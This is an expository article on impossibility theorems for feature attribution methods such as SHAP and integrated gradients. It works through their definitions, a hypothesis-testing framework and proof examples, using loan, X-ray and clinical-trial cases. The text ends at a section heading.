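# Impossibility theorems on what feature attributions can reveal

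## What do feature attribution scores measure, and what does "complete and linear" mean?

Feature attribution methods are methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. For example, a bank's model might turn an applicant's income, debts and credit history into a probability of default. Given the model and one applicant, a feature attribution method returns a numerical score for each input, meant to represent that input's contribution to the prediction. Researchers have used such scores in work on intensive-care alarms, cancer diagnosis, clinical trials and chemical binding.

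A high score for income does not necessarily mean that a higher income would have changed the result. Impossibility theorems on feature attribution are proofs that inferences of this kind can fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, any method with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how the output responds to changes near the input. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties.

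A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ and returns a number, such as a probability. Each of the $p$ coordinates is a feature, such as an income, a blood value, or the brightness of one pixel. The prediction to explain is $f(x)$ at one particular input $x$. SHAP and integrated gradients also need a baseline to compare $x$ with, which is either a reference input or a distribution $\mu$ of reference inputs.

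*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using a baseline by analogy with how people assign blame to a cause, who compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For images, the paper suggests using an all-black picture to represent the absence of the cause. SHAP users more often use the training data, so their baseline is a distribution.

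The choice of baseline can change the scores greatly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 1/2. With baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because $x_1$ is the same in the baseline and the input and so cannot account for any of the change in $f$. Both results are correct, since each compares the input with a different baseline.

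### SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who took over a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's payoff among its players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. A feature that has "joined the team" keeps its actual value, and a feature that has not joined takes its value from the baseline. The score of feature $j$ is

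$$\Phi^{\mathrm{SHAP}}(f,\mu,x)_j = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\Big( f(x_{S\cup\{j\}}, X_{\mathrm{rest}}) - f(x_S, X_{\mathrm{rest}}) \Big)$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that does not contain $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The term $f(x_S, X_{\mathrm{rest}})$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and all the others have their values in $X$, a baseline input drawn from $\mu$. The large bracket is therefore the change in output when only feature $j$ switches from its baseline value to its actual one. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ switch before $j$ when features switch one at a time in random order. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}$ averages over baselines. The SHAP score is thus the average effect of switching feature $j$ to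 its actual value, over all switching orders and baselines.

This is the marginal version, which fills in the missing features without regard to the ones present. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by a conditional expectation, but they too used the marginal version to make the computation feasible, as does the most common software. The number of sets still doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, beyond which programs estimate the scores from a sample of sets.

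Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces switching by a gradual walk. For a single baseline input $x'$, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{IG}}(f,x',x)_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x-x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is the model's slope in the direction of feature $j$ at that point. The integral averages this slope along the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to input. If the baseline is a distribution, we average the result over that distribution. The method takes little compute for neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough.

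To illustrate completeness and linearity, let $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

SHAP averages over only two orders here. If $x_1$ switches on first, the output rises from 0 to 2, and $x_2$ then adds 1. If $x_2$ switches on first, the output stays at 0 because both terms contain $x_1$, and $x_1$ then adds 3. The average contribution is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 for $x_1$ and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for $x_2$.

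Integrated gradients uses the path $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope in $x_1$ is $2 + x_2$, which equals $2 + \alpha$ on the path and averages 2.5. The slope in $x_2$ is $x_1$, which equals $\alpha$ on the path and averages 0.5.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley rule do not always agree. For the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients assigns the entire change to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value all along the path, whereas the Shapley rule splits the change equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

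### Completeness and linearity

The scores 2.5 and 0.5 sum to 3, which is exactly the gap between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. That is completeness. In the definition of Bilodeau and colleagues, a method is complete if for every model, baseline and input

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

Completeness is called "efficiency" in game theory and "local accuracy" in Lundberg and Lee. SHAP always satisfies it. Integrated gradients satisfies it only if the model is smooth enough along the path, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original paper's condition, that the model have a gradient almost everywhere, is too weak. For example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ meets that condition, but the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the function has no gradient.

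Linearity, in their sense, concerns models without interactions, meaning models that are a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. A method is linear if, for every such model,

$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = \Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the baseline for feature $j$ alone. Each feature's score is then what it would be if its own function were the whole model. The example above is not of this kind, because the product $x_1x_2$ ties the features together. But $f = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ is.

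Put the two properties together and something useful drops out. By linearity the score of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$, and by completeness a one-feature model must give its single feature the entire difference from the baseline. So the score has to be

$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X_j\sim\mu_j}\, f_j(X_j)$$

For $2x_1 + x_2^2$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the scores are 2 and 9. SHAP and integrated gradients both give these scores, as must any other complete and linear method, because the two properties fully determine the scores on models without interactions.

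"Linearity" usually has another meaning in the wider literature. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for combinations of whole models. If a network computes $a f_1 + b f_2$ from two others, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs. This requirement also applies to models whose features interact, which the definition of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover. Together with completeness and the rule that a feature with no influence on the function scores zero, the version for whole models implies the version for one-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both versions of linearity.

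Researchers wanted these properties partly because testing attribution methods by experiment had proved frustrating. A typical test alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output drops. But the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and the output could drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that no empirical test they could think of separated the faults of the attribution method from those of the model or the altered data, so they turned to axioms.

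Completeness is a natural requirement. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes it as a check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive, which is especially useful when the output matters as a number, as with an insurance premium. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that it lets each score be read as a portion of the change in output, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says it gives meaning to a score's size and sign. The case for linearity is more modest. If the final prediction is a weighted average of several models' predictions, it is convenient for the explanation to be the same weighted average of their explanations.

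Uniqueness theorems added to the appeal of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given way of representing missing features, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy and two other properties. The first is that missing features score zero. The second, which they called consistency, is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. They concluded that methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy, consistency, or both. The argument is elegant, but its premises concern only how to divide a total among features, not how the output changes when a feature moves slightly from its actual value.

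### Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME

Other methods stay close to the input and give up completeness.

The gradient method scores each feature by the model's slope at $x$ and uses no baseline. For $2x_1 + x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the slopes are 3 and 1, which sum to 4, but the model's output is 3.

SmoothGrad averages the slope over many copies of $x$, each with a little random noise added. The result is still a slope rather than a share of the output, so the scores need not sum to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its output at a baseline.

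LIME samples inputs around $x$, fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on those samples, with a penalty on large coefficients, and reports the coefficients as scores. The scores describe the linear approximation, and they also need not sum to the difference that completeness requires.

A one-feature example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the reason for moving away from slopes. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline $x = 0$. They regard this as a serious defect, since only $x$ could have produced the change. Integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 1.

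The score of 1 correctly accounts for the change in output between the baseline and $x = 2$, but it is a poor guide to how the function behaves near that input. If $x$ moves slightly away from 2, the output doesn't change, which matches the gradient of zero.

### How people read the scores

The theorems cast doubt on two common interpretations of the scores. One is that a positive score means raising the feature raises the output. The other is that a score of zero means the feature has no effect.

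*Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* applies Shapley values to a model of risk during surgery and explains a positive attribution as a sign that the feature generally increases the model's output. This is harmless if it means that the patient's actual value, compared with the baseline, raised the predicted risk. But readers can easily take it to mean that a higher value would mean a higher risk, which can be false even for the simplest models. Lundberg and Lee showed that in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the weight is −2 and the value is one unit below average, the score is +2, even though raising the feature would lower the output. A user who knows that the model is linear can correct the misreading by dividing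 the score by that difference, which gives the weight.

How people interpret a score of zero has had consequences in medicine. Cancer trials admit patients by eligibility criteria, such as limits on laboratory values, and strict criteria exclude many people. In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Ruishan Liu and colleagues investigated which criteria a trial could drop. Their program, Trial Pathfinder, imitated completed lung cancer trials using the records of 61,094 patients, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021). The features were the criteria, and the output was the hazard ratio for overall survival, roughly the death rate among patients on the treatment divided by the rate in the comparison group. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* (Ismail, Al-Zoubi and colleagues, 2023) describes a criterion's Shapley value as the average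 change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion, over all combinations of the others.

Liu and colleagues interpreted a value close to zero as meaning that a criterion "had no effect on the hazard ratio" (quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues). Several common criteria had values close to zero, and relaxing the rules roughly doubled the number of eligible patients.

Because a Shapley value is an average, it can hide the effect a criterion has in a particular trial. In an invented example with two criteria, A and B, the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither, 0.90 with A alone, 0.80 with B alone and 0.70 with both. Adding A raises the ratio by 0.10 when B is absent and lowers it by 0.10 when B is present, so A's Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80. The Shapley values alone cannot show whether anything like this occurred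 in the lung cancer data.

Bilodeau and colleagues present the study as a case to which their theorem applies. That seems slightly too strong, since their proof concerns features that vary over an interval, whereas a criterion is either in force or not. The study is still a very good example of treating a Shapley value near zero as a sign of no significant effect, and others have since turned that interpretation into a procedure. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, published in 2024, applied the method to nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with progression-free survival as the outcome. A criterion became a candidate for removal if its Shapley value was −0.01 or higher and it excluded at least 5% of patients. In one of the two patient databases, this removed two criteria per trial on average. The researchers also recalculated the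 hazard ratio directly for the shortened lists of criteria, and it differed from the original by 0.12 on average.

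## How can the reading of an attribution score be tested against random guessing?

Dropping an eligibility criterion because its Shapley value is near zero amounts to running a statistical test, since someone uses the value to choose between two claims about a model, that the criterion matters and that it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues treat an attribution score much as a statistician treats a p-value, as a number from which a user decides whether to reject a hypothesis, and they ask how reliable the decision is. Any way of reading the scores then has error rates, which we can compare with those of someone who never looks at the scores.

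Two examples recur throughout. In the first, a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 0.20 probability of default. The applicant earns $40,000 a year and wants to know whether earning more would lower that probability. In the second, a hospital's model gives an X-ray a 0.70 probability of pneumonia, and a radiologist suspects that the model's output depends on a watermark in the corner of the image.

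### From a question to two sets of models

The user starts by choosing a feature $j$ and a distance $\delta > 0$. Together they define the window

$$W = [\,x_j - \delta,\; x_j + \delta\,]$$

The question is only about how the model behaves when feature $j$ varies within this window and every other feature keeps its actual value. The model's output is then $f(z, x_{-j})$, where $z$ is the value of feature $j$ and $x_{-j}$ is the actual values of the other features. For the applicant, $\delta = 5$ gives a window from 35 to 45 thousand dollars.

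The question depends on the choice of $\delta$. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the watermark is white on black. With $\delta = 0.1$, the radiologist is asking whether a slightly faded watermark would change the diagnosis. Asking whether removing the watermark would change it requires $\delta = 1$, and the answer may be different.

Next come two candidate behaviours, which are functions $g_0$ and $g_1$ on the window. For the applicant they could be

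$$g_0(z) = 0.20 - 0.01\,(z-40), \qquad g_1(z) = 0.20 + 0.01\,(z-40)$$

Under $g_0$, earning 5 thousand dollars more lowers the predicted probability of default to 0.15. Under $g_1$, it raises the probability to 0.25. A flexible network trained on few such applicants can easily have a bump like this, even though it seems odd for higher income to raise the predicted risk.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the model class, the set of all models that the user considers possible before seeing the explanation. Each candidate behaviour picks out a part of it:

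$$\mathcal{F}_i = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : f(z, x_{-j}) = g_i(z) \ \text{for all } z \in W \,\}, \qquad i = 0, 1$$

The null hypothesis is that the bank's model belongs to $\mathcal{F}_0$, and the alternative is that it belongs to $\mathcal{F}_1$. Two models in $\mathcal{F}_0$ agree inside the window but may disagree outside it. For example, at an income of 90 thousand dollars, one might predict a default probability of 0.02 and the other 0.60.

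Most models in $\mathcal{F}$ belong to neither set, and the framework doesn't count any output on those models as an error. This makes testing easier, because the test only has to separate two precisely described behaviours. A real applicant can't narrow the possibilities to two.

The last ingredient is the test, a function

$$h : \mathbb{R}^p \to [0,1]$$

The hypothesis test takes the list of scores $\Phi(f,\mu,x)$, one for each of the $p$ features, and outputs the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis. The user always rejects it if the output is 1, always accepts it if the output is 0, and otherwise decides at random, rejecting it with the given probability.

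Almost any way of interpreting scores fits this description. The test could be a threshold, a lookup table, a second neural network trained to read SHAP values, or an experienced analyst. The user may also tailor it to the input, baseline, model class and pair of hypotheses, because these are all known in advance. However, the user may not enter an income of 45 thousand dollars into the bank's model and look at the output. Computing the scores may have taken thousands of such queries, but $h$ receives only the scores. The framework therefore measures how much the scores themselves reveal, regardless of the reader's skill, so a negative result is much stronger than a finding that people misread SHAP plots.

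### Specificity and sensitivity

A good test should accept the null hypothesis when it holds and reject it when the alternative holds. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the two abilities separately:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[\,1 - h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

The symbol $\inf$ (infimum) means the greatest lower bound, which in simple cases is the smallest value. Specificity is therefore the probability of a correct acceptance for the least favourable model in $\mathcal{F}_0$, and sensitivity is the probability of a correct rejection for the least favourable model in $\mathcal{F}_1$. A perfect test has both equal to 1.

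In the standard vocabulary of statistics, rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error. The worst-case rates of these errors are $1 - \mathrm{Spec}(h)$ and $1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$. (Bilodeau and colleagues attach the two names the other way round in their text, which doesn't affect their formulas.)

Suppose first that the bank uses a linear model and that the average income in the baseline is 50 thousand dollars. The SHAP score for income is the slope times $40 - 50 = -10$. The slope is −0.01 for a model that follows $g_0$ and +0.01 for one that follows $g_1$, so the scores are +0.10 and −0.10 respectively. A test that rejects the null hypothesis when the score is negative is therefore right for every model in both sets, and its specificity and sensitivity are both 1.

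People commonly read a positive score as meaning that more income raises the predicted risk. This reading is wrong for all of these models, so both of its measures are 0.

Suppose the model class also includes one nonlinear model that follows $g_1$ inside the window but whose score for income is +0.10. The first test wrongly accepts the null hypothesis for this model, so the test's sensitivity drops from 1 to 0, no matter how many linear models it still gets right.

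This standard looks harsh, and its fairness is disputed. The reasoning is that the applicant faces one particular model and doesn't know which. If a test works for some models in $\mathcal{F}_1$ and fails for others, the applicant can rely on it only with some reason to think that the bank's model is one for which it works. Such a reason is additional knowledge about the model, so it belongs in the definition of $\mathcal{F}$. A user who knows that the model is linear should take the class of linear models as $\mathcal{F}$, and the test is then perfect again. One could instead average over the models in each set, but that requires a probability for each model, which the framework doesn't assume the user has.

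Worst-case standards of this kind are ordinary in statistics. A significance level of 5% is a promise that the type I error rate is at most 5% for every possibility the null hypothesis allows. Gao, Harshaw and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models*, apply the same standard to randomised experiments in which one participant's treatment may affect another's outcome. They ask whether the data can expose a wrong model of these spillovers, and they judge a test by the sum of its worst-case type I and type II error rates. In the notation used here this sum is

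$$(1 - \mathrm{Spec}(h)) + (1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)) = 2 - \big(\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h)\big)$$

so a sum of errors below one is the same thing as specificity and sensitivity adding up to more than one. There is one difference in where the uncertainty comes from. In an experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment. An attribution test involves no noise in the data, since the model is fixed and the scores are exact, and the only randomness is the coin that the user may choose to toss.

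### What counts as random guessing

Consider a user who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with a fixed probability $\tau$. The test is the constant function $h \equiv \tau$. For every model in $\mathcal{F}_0$ the probability of a correct acceptance is $1 - \tau$, so the infimum is $1-\tau$ too. For every model in $\mathcal{F}_1$ the probability of a correct rejection is $\tau$. Hence

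$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = 1 - \tau = 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

whatever the model class, the attribution method or the question. With $\tau = 0.5$ both measures are 0.5. With $\tau = 0$ the user never rejects, which gives perfect specificity and no sensitivity. Gao and colleagues make the point that controlling type I errors is by itself no achievement, because a test that never rejects controls them perfectly. A radiologist who declares every model free of watermark problems will never accuse one wrongly.

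The standard way to show this trade-off is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate, $1 - \mathrm{Spec}$, on the horizontal axis. A perfect test is at the top left corner. As $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1, the constant tests trace out the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Points above the diagonal have $\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} > 1$, which means they do better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that for a complete and linear method and a rich enough model class, no test $h$ lies above the diagonal. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same framework and dividing line to Shapley values of training examples.

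Accuracy, the share of correct answers, would be a worse measure than specificity and sensitivity. If 90 of 100 pneumonia models ignore the watermark, a radiologist who always answers "ignores it" is right 90% of the time without looking at anything. Her specificity of 1 and sensitivity of 0 show that she never identifies a model that uses the watermark.

Reversing the answers of a test that falls below the diagonal may not help in the worst-case version of the ROC picture, although it puts the test above the diagonal when the curves come from counting successes and failures. Suppose a threshold test is right for some models and wrong for others in each of the two sets. The test is deterministic, so its probability of being right about any one model is either 0 or 1, and both infima are 0. The reversed test is wrong exactly where the original was right, so it also fails for at least one model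 in each set, and both of its infima are 0 as well. By this standard, both tests are worse than a coin toss. Reversing the popular reading of the sign in the linear example gave a perfect test because that reading was wrong about every model.

A threshold test that uses no randomness can therefore have a worst-case sensitivity of only 0 or 1, and the same is true of its specificity. The curves that researchers draw for real networks, by moving a threshold and counting correct answers, show average performance over the particular models they trained.

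### Three questions users ask

Practical questions are broader than a choice between two exact behaviours such as $g_0$ and $g_1$. The applicant doesn't care whether the predicted risk falls by exactly 0.01 per thousand dollars. The framework allows for these broader questions by letting $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ be any two sets of models that don't overlap.

Adding models to either hypothesis never makes the test's task easier, because the infimum over a set is never higher than the infimum over a subset. So if no test can beat random guessing on $g_0$ against $g_1$, none can beat it when the null hypothesis includes every model that follows $g_0$ and the alternative includes every model that follows $g_1$. This is why a theorem about two artificial-looking curves also has consequences for models used on loans and X-rays.

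**Local sensitivity** is the question of how strongly the output responds when the feature moves within the window. One way to put it as a test is to choose two amounts $a < b$ and set

$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{ f : |f(z,x_{-j}) - f(x)| \le a \ \text{for all } z \in W \}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_1 = \{ f : |f(z,x_{-j}) - f(x)| \ge b \ \text{for some } z \in W \}$$

With $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.05$, the applicant asks whether a change in income of up to 5,000 dollars could shift the predicted risk by at least five percentage points, or by no more than one. Users implicitly answer a question like this when they rank features by the size of their scores and assume the model responds most to those at the top.

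**Recourse** is about direction. As Bilodeau and colleagues put it, the task is to distinguish a model that increases in feature $j$ near the input from one that decreases. For the applicant, whose aim is a lower number, the sets are

$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{ f : f(z,x_{-j}) \ \text{decreases in } z \text{ on } W \}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_1 = \{ f : f(z,x_{-j}) \ \text{increases in } z \text{ on } W \}$$

The usual test uses the sign of the score. The null hypothesis is that the model's output rises with income across the window, so the applicant should try to earn more, and the alternative is that it falls, so a higher income would count against them. Either kind of error would therefore lead the applicant to change their income in the wrong direction. A model whose output first rises and then falls across the window fits neither hypothesis.

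This is a modest notion of recourse, since an applicant wants the loan, and a fall in predicted risk from 0.20 to 0.19 may not secure it. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) define recourse more generally, with a utility function that specifies which changes in the decision matter to the user. But the modest version is the right one for a negative result, because someone who can't tell from the scores whether to raise or lower a feature can hardly use them to plan how to get approved.

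**Spurious features** are features that the model should ignore but may be using, like the watermark. The null hypothesis is that the model is constant in the feature near the input, and the alternative is that it varies noticeably, by at least some amount $\varepsilon > 0$:

$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{ f : f(z,x_{-j}) = f(x) \ \text{for all } z \in W \}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_1 = \{ f : |f(z,x_{-j}) - f(x)| \ge \varepsilon \ \text{for some } z \in W \}$$

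This is local sensitivity with $a = 0$ and $b = \varepsilon$. The published definition in Bilodeau and colleagues uses the absolute value of $f$ where it should use the absolute value of the change in $f$. Read literally, it would count a pneumonia model as sensitive to the watermark even if the model returns 0.70 whatever happens to the watermark. The usual test rejects the null hypothesis when the score is far enough from zero. A type I error here means concluding that the model uses a watermark it ignores, which wastes some time. A type II error means missing the model's reliance on the watermark, and the model may then fail on X-rays from a hospital that uses no watermark.

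The threshold $\varepsilon$ leaves a gap between the two sets. Without it, the alternative would include models whose output changes by one part in a billion, and missing those shouldn't count against a test. Gao and colleagues also require a gap, because possibilities just outside the null hypothesis are practically indistinguishable from those inside it.

A watermark also consists of many pixels, and checking them one at a time can miss it. Suppose the model reacts whenever at least half of the watermark's 200 pixels are bright. Darkening any single pixel changes nothing, so the model is constant in each pixel and passes all 200 tests, although its output depends on the watermark. Letting the pixels vary together fixes this. The window becomes a box in which each of the 200 brightness values may vary by up to $\delta$, and the null hypothesis is that the output stays the same everywhere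 in the box. Bilodeau and colleagues give definitions for several features at once in an appendix.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately recreated the watermark problem so that they would know the right answer. They planted signals such as a text tag in training images, including images for two medical tasks, to obtain models that verifiably relied on those signals. They then scored attribution methods on both detecting the signal and raising false alarms. These measures are closely related to sensitivity and one minus specificity, but they apply to particular trained models instead of every model in a class. The study also focused on users who do not know what the spurious signal is, a difficulty the formal test leaves out, since the radiologist in the example already suspects the watermark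 and knows which pixels to ask about.

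## Why can models with the same attribution score behave in opposite ways?

In the loan example, it is easy to build a nonlinear model that rises through the window but gives income the same score as a model that falls. Once the model class includes such a model, the sign of income's score no longer reliably indicates whether a model rises or falls there.

In this example, the baseline is a single reference income of 50 thousand dollars, and the models depend on income alone. The linear model $0.20 - 0.01\,(z-40)$ predicts a risk of 0.20 at the applicant's income of 40 thousand and 0.10 at the baseline, so the score for income is +0.10. A kinked model has the same score if its predicted risk rises by 0.01 per thousand dollars from 35 to 45 thousand, where it reaches 0.25, and then falls linearly to 0.10 at 50 thousand, because it also predicts 0.20 for the applicant and 0.10 at the baseline.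 But an extra 5 thousand dollars of income lowers the applicant's predicted risk to 0.15 under the linear model and raises it to 0.25 under the kinked one.

The score here depends only on the outputs at 40 and 50, where the two models agree. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under any complete and linear method, models with any two local behaviours can receive the same score.

### The two theorems

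Their Theorem 3.4 concerns a single behaviour. Take any function $g$ on the window $W$ and any real number $\varphi$. If the method $\Phi$ is complete and linear, the model class contains a model $f$ with

$$f(z, x_{-j}) = g(z) \ \text{ for all } z \in W \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = \varphi$$

So any local behaviour can occur with any score. The theorem requires a model class rich enough to contain $g$ with straight lines attached at its ends, and a baseline that puts some probability outside the window.

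Theorem 3.3 draws the consequence for hypothesis tests. For any two behaviours $g_0$ and $g_1$, and any test $h$ that reads the scores,

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

Random guessing already attains this bound, so using the scores cannot guarantee a better result than guessing. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) interprets the result similarly, as showing that attributions often fail to test properties of a model in general settings.

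Theorem 3.3 follows from Theorem 3.4 in a few lines, so it's easier to prove 3.4 first.

### Proof that any score fits any local behaviour

Start with a model that uses only feature $j$, so that $f(x) = f_j(x_j)$. This model has no interactions, so linearity and completeness together fix all its scores. The other features score zero, and feature $j$ scores

$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X_j\sim\mu_j}\, f_j(X_j)$$

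The right-hand side contains the function's value at one point and its average over the baseline, but not its slope at $x_j$. Even after we fix the function inside the window, we can change the average by changing the function outside it.

To do so, write $a = x_j - \delta$ and $b = x_j + \delta$ for the edges of the window, and suppose that some of the baseline lies to the left of $a$. (If it all lies to the right, use the mirror image.) Let $f_j$ equal $g$ inside the window, stay at $g(b)$ to the right of it, and follow a straight line of slope $s$ to the left of it:

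$$f_j(z) = g(a) - s\,(a - z) \qquad \text{for } z < a$$

Let $m$ be the baseline average of $f_j$ when $s = 0$. Let $d$ be the average distance by which baseline values fall short of $a$, counting zero for those that don't. Tilting the line to slope $s$ changes the average from $m$ to $m - sd$, so the score becomes

$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = g(x_j) - m + s\,d$$

Since $d$ is positive, we can solve for the slope that gives the desired score $\varphi$:

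$$s = \frac{\varphi - g(x_j) + m}{d}$$

That completes the proof. The formula for $s$ also shows that the line may have to be very steep when $d$ is small, which happens if very little of the baseline lies outside the window or if that part lies only just outside.

Bilodeau and colleagues' published construction uses an interval around $x_j$ and sets the function to zero outside it, which can create a jump at the interval's ends. If the interval is the feature's whole range, no inputs lie outside it, so the resulting model is continuous whenever $g$ is.

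The proof also works for models that use more than income, as a bank's would. We can add the same functions of debts, credit history and so on to every model. The other features then get scores that are the same for all the models, and the output near $x$ shifts by a constant, which we can subtract.

The models in the proof are also among those on which SHAP works best. Günther and colleagues note that earlier work guarantees that SHAP recovers the components of an additive model. The score in the proof is correct, and equals exactly the amount by which $f_j(x_j)$ exceeds its baseline average. But this gives only one value of the component function and doesn't determine the function's shape near $x_j$. The failure therefore doesn't come from the usual causes of misleading SHAP values, which are interactions between features and correlations that make some combinations of inputs unrealistic.

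### Three functions with a score of 1

A small example makes it possible to check everything by hand. There is one feature, its actual value is $x = 0$, the window runs from −0.25 to 0.25, and the baseline is the single point −1. Three models all return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

- The rising model has slope 1 everywhere, so it goes from 0.75 to 1.25 across the window.
- The flat model has slope 4/3 to the left of the window, reaches 1 at the window's left edge, and stays there.
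- The falling model has slope 5/3 to the left of the window, reaches 1.25 at the left edge, and then falls with slope −1 to 0.75 at the right edge.

What happens to the right of the window doesn't matter, because neither the input nor the baseline lies there.

With one feature, the SHAP score is the change in output when that feature switches from −1 to 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 in all three models, so each score is 1.

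Integrated gradients walks from −1 to 0 and averages the slope on the way. Three quarters of the path lie to the left of the window, where the slope is $s$, and one quarter lies inside it, where the slope is $w$. The score is therefore

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\,s + \tfrac{1}{4}\,w$$

Integrated gradients gives 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 for the rising model, 1 + 0 = 1 for the flat model, and 5/4 − 1/4 = 1 for the falling model, where the first term comes from outside the window and the second from inside it. The kinks don't affect these sums, because the path crosses each of them at a single point. Integrated gradients does no better than SHAP here, even though it includes the slope inside the window, because it adds this slope to the slopes further away. In the falling model, a steeper climb outside the window exactly offsets the fall inside it.

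The plain gradient at 0 would be different for each of the three models, but Günther and colleagues prove that gradients also have limits on complex models.

For an arbitrary score $\varphi$, we set the same expression equal to $\varphi$ and solve for the function's slope to the left of the window, which gives $s = (4\varphi - w)/3$. The table lists this slope for nine models.

| Slope inside the window | Left slope for a score of −1 | Left slope for a score of 0 | Left slope for a score of 1 |
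|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| 0 | −4/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The models in each column have the same score but behave differently near the input, while those in each row behave identically near the input but have different scores. Larger scores are just as easy to produce. For example, a model that is flat in the window gets a score of 10 if its slope to the left is 40/3.

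These functions are simple even by the standards of small neural networks. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0, u)$ from a weighted sum $u$ of their inputs. For values of $z$ from −1 up to the right edge of the window, the rising model is $\max(0, z+1)$, and the falling model is

$$\tfrac{5}{3}\max(0, z+1) - \tfrac{8}{3}\max(0, z+0.25)$$

The flat model has the same form as the falling one, with both coefficients equal to 4/3, so no model here needs more than two units. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong. A user therefore can't dismiss all the counterexamples as too complicated for real training to produce.

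### From a shared score to random guessing

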